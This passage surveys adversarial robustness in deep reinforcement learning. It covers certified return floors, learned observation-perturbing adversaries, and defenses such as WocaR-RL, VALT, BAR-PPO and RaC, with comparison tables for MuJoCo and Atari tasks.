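The tree search follows the paths that Zhang and colleagues considered impractical to follow. It uses a version of the agent that averages its action values over many noisy copies of each observation, which makes the values change slowly. At each state, the search computes how large a perturbation must be before another action can win. Rescale the averaged values so that they lie between 0 and 1, and let q₁ be the highest and q₂ another action's value. No perturbation smaller than

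(σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)]

can make the second action overtake the first. With σ = 0.1 and values of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3, the second action needs a perturbation of at least 0.042 and the third at least 0.068. At a budget of 0.05, the search therefore has to follow two branches from this state, and at 0.07 three. The lowest return at the end of any branch is the certified floor.

These are straight-line distances over the whole observation. Changing every pixel of an 84 × 84 screen by one brightness level gives a distance of 84/255 = 0.33, so a radius of 0.042 covers only a small part of the box used in the SA-DQN tests.

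Over a wide range of budgets, the floor from the tree search equaled the return under PGD. Both therefore equaled the worst-case return, and no learned adversary could do more damage from that start. The tree search also distinguished between agents that PGD could not, since some had the same return under attack but very different floors. On Pong, however, it gave a floor above zero only for small budgets and little noise.

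The result holds for one starting state in a game without randomness, and the search can grow exponentially with episode length. The confidence level also falls as the search tree grows, because each average over noisy copies has some chance of being wrong. With a 5 percent chance of error at each state, the chance that every average is right drops below one half after 14 states that the adversary can attack. A large tree therefore needs a much lower error rate per state, which requires many more noisy copies.

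### Risk-sensitive floors

An expected return can hide rare disasters, so Li and colleagues bound the exponential utility

(1/β) · log E[exp(β · return)]

with a negative β. For β close to zero, this is approximately the mean return plus β/2 times its variance, so unreliable agents score lower. An agent that earns 0 or 10 with equal probability has a mean return of 5, but at β = −0.2 its utility is only 2.8.

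The method extends a framework from *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which computes a floor on the mean return directly by optimization. It first bounds how much the attack can change the probabilities of whole episodes, then finds the probabilities within that bound that give the lowest mean return. Li and colleagues derive the bound by assuming that the adversary perturbs only the first observation. They argue that the effects carry through the episode, but an adversary that acts at every step violates this assumption. The theorem by Kumar and colleagues again supplies the missing proof, by showing that the bound for a first-step perturbation still holds when the adversary spreads the same total budget over the episode.

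Li and colleagues computed floors for Lunar Lander, CartPole and a machine that needs timely repairs. On Lunar Lander, the noise had a standard deviation σ of 0.05 and the budgets ε ran up to 1. For budgets on the summed size, any outcome's probability can change by at most 2Φ(ε/2σ) − 1, which is already 68 percentage points at a budget of 0.1 and 99.7 at 0.3. Above 0.3, the certificate can guarantee little more than the worst result the noise alone might cause.

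Training agents to avoid risk usually raised their floors. On Lunar Lander, the floors rose as the training value of β went from −0.3 to −0.7, then fell at −0.8, where the agents became too cautious. Without attacking the agents, it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from a higher worst-case return and how much from behavior that is easier to certify.

### What a learned adversary adds to a proof

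An agent's worst-case return lies between its certified floor and its return under any attack. Suppose an agent has a floor of 2,000 and a return of 3,500 under PGD. If a learned adversary lowers the return to 2,200, the floor is almost exact, since a better proof could raise it by at most 200. If many well-trained adversaries all fail to push the return much below 3,500, the floor is probably well below the true worst case.

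Kumar and colleagues' attack on undefended DQN agents uses its budget whenever the critic predicts a large enough loss. A tester could pursue the question they left open with a learned director, which could find out which moments matter if it also observes the remaining budget. The director's actor would have to average gradients over many noise draws, since a perturbation that works for one draw may fail for the next.

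Attacks can also make a certificate faster to compute. When a game has no negative rewards, CROP's tree search drops any branch that has already earned as much as the lowest return of any complete trajectory found so far. Wu and colleagues suggest using attacks to find a low return early, because a stronger attack lets the search skip more branches.

If an attack pushes the return below a certified floor by more than sampling error, there is a mistake somewhere, possibly in the attack. For example, the proofs for smoothed agents assume that the adversary chooses its perturbation before the agent draws its noise for that step, so an adversary that reads the noise first is outside the guarantee. Kumar and colleagues also allow the adversary to perturb each video frame only once, when it first appears, and that perturbation then stays in the agent's memory. An attack that perturbs the stored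 frames again at every step breaks this rule.

The mistake may also be in the certificate's code. In Li and colleagues' printed procedure for sampling returns, the exponential is applied at every time step, although it should be applied once to the total. With β = −0.5 and two steps with a reward of −1 each, the correct utility is −2, but the printed loop gives +0.65. This may be only a misprint, and an ordinary run without an adversary would expose an error this large. Smaller errors could produce a floor that looks plausible until a strong attack pushes the return below it.

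The strictest check is to replay a fully certified run under attack, using the same random draws, and compare the actions step by step. If a perturbation within the budget changes even one action, the certificate or its code is wrong, and the tester doesn't need to average over episodes to show it.

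## Later defenses under learned adversaries

Training an agent against a learned adversary roughly doubles the experience required, because the adversary must be trained too. Several defenses published after PA-AD are designed to give the same benefit without using a learned adversary during training. SA-RL and PA-AD are used only to test the finished agent.

### A critic that expects further attacks

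*Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (2022) introduced the first of these defenses, WocaR-RL (worst-case-aware robust reinforcement learning), alongside its tests of SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN. A smoothness penalty keeps an agent's errors small but does not train it to avoid situations in which a small error greatly reduces its reward.

WocaR-RL supplies that reason with a second critic, which estimates what an action is worth if an adversary perturbs every later observation. For a recorded step with reward r and next state s′, the critic's target is

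r + γ · min Q(s′, a′),

where the minimum runs over the actions a′ that the adversary could make the agent take in s′. This is the Bellman equation for the optimal adversary, with a search over actions in place of the search over observations. Suppose the reward is 4, the agent's own next action is worth 300, and the adversary could cause an action worth 250. With γ = 0.99, the target is 4 + 247.5 = 251.5, whereas an ordinary critic would use 301. The critic learns from steps the agent has already taken, so it needs no extra experience.

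Computing exactly which actions the adversary can cause is hard, so WocaR-RL uses convex relaxations to enclose them in a larger set. Solving the equation exactly with this larger set would give a lower bound on the worst-case value, and so a certified return. But the trained critic only approximates that solution, and the method does not bound the error. The critic is fitted to a limited sample of states, and an attack may lead the agent to others. For torques, the minimum comes from 50 steps of gradient descent, and if the search stops at an action worth 280, the target is almost 30 points too high.

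The developers compared the critic's estimates with the return under PA-AD during training, and the two followed the same trend. But training rescales the rewards, so the two curves have different units and cannot show whether the estimate stays below the true return.

Training then favors actions with high worst-case values. It also includes a smoothness penalty, weighted more heavily in states where the best and worst actions differ greatly in value. In Pong, for example, the weight is large when the ball is close to the agent's paddle.

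WocaR-RL's developers reported that on Walker2d it earned 20 percent more return than PA-ATLA under the strongest attack, with about half the training samples and running time. They ran the attacks themselves and retrained the PA-ATLA agents for the comparison. The PA-ATLA walker had learned to hop on one leg, while the WocaR-RL walker lowered its body. The developers thought the hopping might be a sign of overfitting to one adversary.

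On Atari at a budget of 3/255, WocaR-RL had the highest return under PA-AD on all four games tested, ahead of SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN. On RoadRunner, PA-AD still lowered its return from 44,156 to 8,239. Under the same attack, SA-DQN scored 5,516 and RADIAL-DQN scored 1,290. A 10-step PGD attack lowered WocaR-RL's return to 38,720, so a tester who used only PGD would have reported a loss of 12 percent instead of 81 percent.

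### One critic for both sides

Off-policy algorithms such as SAC reuse old experience and often need far fewer steps than PPO. They combine poorly with ATLA because the adversary has to learn from the current agent's behavior, which changes with every update. In June 2025, Nakanishi and colleagues proposed virtual alternative training (VALT), which removes the adversary's separate learning process.

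VALT relies on a symmetry between the two sides. Leaving aside SAC's bonus for random behavior, the value to the adversary of showing ŝ in state s is

Q_adv(s, ŝ) = −E[Q(s, a)], with a drawn from π(· | ŝ).

If the agent's critic Q already accounts for continued attack, it can also rank the adversary's options, so the adversary needs no critic or training of its own.

VALT's adversary chooses observations partly at random. In VALT-SOFT, it shows each permitted observation with a probability proportional to exp(−V/α), where V is the value the agent would be left with and a smaller α makes the adversary favor damaging observations more strongly. If the only two permitted observations would leave values of 300 and 290, the adversary shows the second 73 percent of the time for α = 10 and 99 percent for α = 2. VALT-EPS mixes random observations with the worst one that PGD can find.

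Nakanishi and colleagues attacked the agents, again using adversaries trained with both PPO and SAC. They tuned the learned attacks and reported the lowest return for the median agent. They also ran PGD on each SAC agent's critic, and this was sometimes the strongest attack. On Ant, VALT-SOFT had a return of 6,719 without an attack and at least 3,684 under every learned adversary, but only 2,757 under PGD on its critic.

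The critic is a weakness of the design when the attacker has full access. It estimates how much a perturbation will hurt the policy, including the effect of later perturbations, and an attacker can use those estimates without training anything. WocaR-RL trains a similar critic, so a thorough test of it should include an attack that uses that critic.

VALT needed only 0.5 to 3 million steps, compared with 10 to 20 million for the ATLA agents in the same tests. Its advantage in robustness depended on the task:

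- On HalfCheetah, VALT-EPS had a minimum of 4,647 across all attacks, the highest of any agent in the comparison.
- On Walker2d, SAC with an ordinary smoothness penalty had a higher minimum than VALT-SOFT (5,180 against 4,981), a gap that could easily be chance over 20 episodes.
- On Hopper, even undefended SAC kept 2,979 of its clean return of 3,199.
- On Ant, PPO with a smoothness penalty had the highest minimum, 3,196.

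### When the best policy is also robust

In the three-state example, the policy with the best clean return was the worst under attack. A line of work that began in 2024 argues that in most practical tasks, the same policy can be optimal both with and without an attack. It uses the intrinsic state-adversarial MDP (ISA-MDP), in which the adversary may only report states that have the same optimal action as the true state. A policy that takes the optimal action in every state therefore still acts optimally under attack and keeps its full return.

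The argument depends on whether perturbations within a realistic budget satisfy this restriction. Changing pixels by one brightness level does not move the ball in Pong, so it rarely changes which joystick move is best. A walker's best torques vary continuously with its posture, so almost any change in the reported posture calls for slightly different torques. This strictly violates the restriction, although the resulting loss may be small. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (December 2025) uses the usual perturbation boxes for its MuJoCo experiments, and these do not enforce the restriction.

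According to that study, strong adversaries can trap the agent at a poor policy, which is why training still produces a tradeoff even if one policy is best for both goals. Its small example has two states, two actions and a γ of 0.9, and the adversary may report either state. Always taking action 1 is best with or without an attack and earns an average of 1.03 over the two starting states. Always taking action 2 earns −0.65.

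Suppose training starts from the policy that always takes action 2. If the agent instead takes action 1 in the second state 10 percent of the time, its clean return rises to −0.62. But an adversary can swap the reported states so that the agent takes action 1 in the first state instead, and its return falls to −0.82. Training against that adversary pushes the agent back to always taking action 2, although a larger change would have helped. In the study's experiment, training from about a third of the starting policies ended at a poor policy of this kind.

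The same pattern appeared on MuJoCo. On Ant, a PPO agent trained against the strongest adversary had a clean return of 1,709, and its lowest return across six attacks was 1,648. Ordinary PPO had a clean return of 5,381, but its lowest return under attack was −3,107. Across the four tasks, adversarial training lowered the clean return by 32 to 72 percent.

The proposed remedy, BARPO, trains against a weaker adversary that uses MAD's objective of moving the action distribution as far as possible. It also keeps an ordinary training term for clean observations. The supporting theorem shows that an adversary following the gradient of the return must do damage if it noticeably changes the action distribution. It does not show the same for an adversary that only maximizes this change, and MAD often fails to do damage. A weaker adversary may still be useful in training, where the aim is to avoid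 the traps.

The researchers compared the PPO version, BAR-PPO, with PPO, SA-PPO, RADIAL-PPO and WocaR-RL. They trained 17 agents per method, ran the attacks themselves and reported medians. BAR-PPO had the highest minimum reward on all four tasks: 1,340 on Hopper, 2,699 on Walker2d, 3,181 on HalfCheetah and 2,825 on Ant. Its lead over the next method was 154 percent on Walker2d but only 4 percent on Hopper, where chance could explain the difference.

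The comparison left out PA-ATLA, whose minimums in Sun and colleagues' tests were higher on every task except Walker2d. The PA-AD attack also found each perturbation with a single FGSM step, whereas Sun and colleagues used 30 gradient steps against defended Atari agents. PA-AD was still the strongest attack on BAR-PPO on three of the four tasks, and a better search for perturbations might lower BAR-PPO's returns on those tasks further.

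### Smoothness as a constraint

Adding SA-PPO's smoothness penalty to other defenses usually makes them more robust. In September 2026, Andam and colleagues tried to explain this by deriving new upper bounds on the return lost under attack. For RADIAL, the bound is

−1/(1 − γ) × (average advantage of the attacked actions) + constant × (average total variation distance).

An action's advantage is its value minus the average value of the policy's actions in that state. The first term measures the harm from worse actions in states the clean agent visits. The second, which is SA-PPO's penalty, accounts for the attack leading the agent to other states.

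The bound for WocaR-RL has the same form but adds nothing to the SA-PPO bound. Its first term is the negative of the lost return. Moving that term to the other side and dividing by two gives the SA-PPO bound, so the argument for combining these two methods depends on the experiments.

Experiments strongly support using the smoothness penalty. It raised WocaR-RL's minimum return from 185 to 4,444 on Walker2d and from −89 to 4,397 on HalfCheetah, and RADIAL's minimum on Walker2d from 543 to 3,977. WocaR-RL probably did poorly without the penalty because an adversary could cause very bad actions in almost every state, so every choice had a low worst-case value and the critic offered little guidance. The original WocaR-RL already includes a weighted smoothness penalty, so the version with the penalty is the fairer test of the method.

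Andam and colleagues also proposed a family of methods called robustness as a constraint (RaC). Instead of fixing the weight λ of the penalty, the user sets a tolerated loss, such as 20 percent of the current return. After each batch of experience, the algorithm updates

λ ← max(0, λ + step size × (estimated loss − tolerated loss)).

RaC-SA and RaC-Radial estimate the loss from the corresponding bounds, which are very loose. With γ = 0.99, RaC-SA could meet a 20 percent tolerance only if the average total variation distance were at most 0.001. In practice, λ may rise to its upper limit and stay there. Andam and colleagues chose that limit by testing four values, much as other developers choose a fixed weight.

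Meeting the tolerance in training also would not guarantee meeting it under attack. On Hopper, RaC-Radial trained with a 20 percent tolerance lost 43 percent of its return under SA-RL. A stricter tolerance does not reliably help. On HalfCheetah under Robust Sarsa, RaC-Radial kept a return of 4,680 with a 20 percent tolerance but only 888 with a 10 percent tolerance.

### The newest defenses side by side

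The table compares results on the three tasks that all the recent studies share. The studies also use the same budgets and the same three attack families. For VALT, the SA-RL and PA-AD columns show the lower of the returns under PPO-trained and SAC-trained adversaries. The last column covers every attack in each study, including PGD on VALT's critic.

| Task | Defense | No attack | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD | Lowest |
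|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | VALT-EPS | 3,297 | 3,358 | 3,212 | 3,255 | 3,212 |
| Hopper | VALT-SOFT | 3,228 | 3,462 | 3,034 | 3,031 | 2,986 |
| Hopper | BAR-PPO | 3,684 | 1,340 | 1,728 | 1,908 | 1,340 |
| Hopper | RaC-SA | 2,276 | 1,227 | 1,074 | 1,112 | 1,074 |
| Hopper | RaC-Radial | 2,617 | 1,526 | 1,487 | 1,525 | 1,487 |
| Walker2d | VALT-EPS | 5,901 | 5,486 | 4,883 | 3,442 | 3,442 |
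| Walker2d | VALT-SOFT | 5,604 | 5,490 | 5,249 | 4,981 | 4,981 |
| Walker2d | BAR-PPO | 4,732 | 4,646 | 4,285 | 2,699 | 2,699 |
| Walker2d | RaC-SA | 5,763 | 4,858 | 3,866 | 4,339 | 3,866 |
| Walker2d | RaC-Radial | 5,585 | 4,849 | 4,845 | 4,644 | 4,644 |
| HalfCheetah | VALT-EPS | 6,027 | 5,834 | 5,216 | 5,396 | 4,647 |
| HalfCheetah | VALT-SOFT | 5,881 | 5,434 | 3,584 | 4,449 | 3,584 |
| HalfCheetah | BAR-PPO | 4,837 | 4,265 | 3,894 | 3,181 | 3,181 |
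| HalfCheetah | RaC-SA | 4,983 | 4,802 | 4,818 | 4,831 | 4,802 |
| HalfCheetah | RaC-Radial | 5,903 | 4,681 | 3,728 | 4,510 | 3,728 |

Each defense's own developers reported its figures, and their methods differ in ways that affect the ranking. The VALT and BAR-PPO rows give the median agent's ordinary mean, over 20 and 50 episodes respectively. The RaC rows give the interquartile mean of the agent that did best under attack, but they also come from the largest search for adversaries.

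Using the interquartile mean affects the comparison most on Walker2d. Under Robust Sarsa, RaC-Radial had an interquartile mean of 4,849 but a standard deviation of 2,002. If every episode ended either in success with about that return or in an immediate fall, about 22 percent were falls and the ordinary mean was about 3,800. WocaR-RL with the smoothness penalty had a lower interquartile mean in its worst case, 4,444, but its standard deviation was 842, which by the same rough calculation gives an ordinary mean of about 4,300. A developer who wants to avoid falls might therefore prefer WocaR-RL, even though it ranks lower in the published comparison.

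On Hopper, both VALT agents kept over 90 percent of their clean return, while none of the PPO-based defenses in the table kept more than 57 percent. Undefended SAC did nearly as well as VALT, so most of this advantage comes from SAC, the underlying algorithm. SAC's advantage does not carry over to the other tasks, where undefended SAC agents lost almost all their return or ran backwards.

### The same defense tested by different teams

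All three recent studies used SA-PPO and WocaR-RL as baselines, so their results show how closely separate tests of the same method agree. The table gives the lowest return across each study's attacks, with Sun and colleagues' results for SA-PPO as a reference.

| Defense | Tested by | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-PPO | Sun and colleagues | 856 | 1,042 | 2,512 | −1,296 |
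| SA-PPO | Nakanishi and colleagues | 1,528 | 281 | 2,839 | 3,196 |
| SA-PPO | *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* | 1,286 | 997 | 1,443 | 2,355 |
| SA-PPO | Andam and colleagues | 1,129 | 401 | 3,796 | not tested |
| WocaR-RL | Nakanishi and colleagues | 1,575 | 3,791 | 1,566 | −637 |
| WocaR-RL | *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* | 1,171 | 1,064 | 2,270 | 1,830 |
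| WocaR-RL, with SA-PPO's penalty | Andam and colleagues | 1,151 | 4,444 | 4,397 | not tested |

SA-PPO's failure on Walker2d is well established, with four teams reporting that their agents kept only between 281 and 1,042 points. Both defenses also lost more than half their clean return in every test on Hopper. Results varied much more on Ant, where SA-PPO's minimum return ranged from −1,296 to 3,196.

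Nakanishi and colleagues' tests only partly confirmed WocaR-RL's reported advantage over PA-ATLA. On Walker2d, WocaR-RL's minimum was more than twice PA-ATLA's, with a fifth of the training steps. It also did better on Hopper but worse on HalfCheetah and Ant. The three studies reported WocaR-RL minimums of 1,064, 3,791 and 4,444 on Walker2d, so it is unclear how robust a typical WocaR-RL agent is there.

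These studies trained their own copies of the baselines, so a difference in their results may come from the agent or from the attack. Attacking the same saved agent with each team's methods would separate the two. Nakanishi and colleagues' SA-PPO walker scored 4,101 points under SA-RL and 3,967 under PA-AD when PPO trained the adversaries, but 293 and 281 when SAC trained them, so testing with PPO alone would have made the walker look robust. Andam and colleagues trained their adversaries only with PPO, so an obvious next test for the RaC agents would be SAC-trained adversaries.
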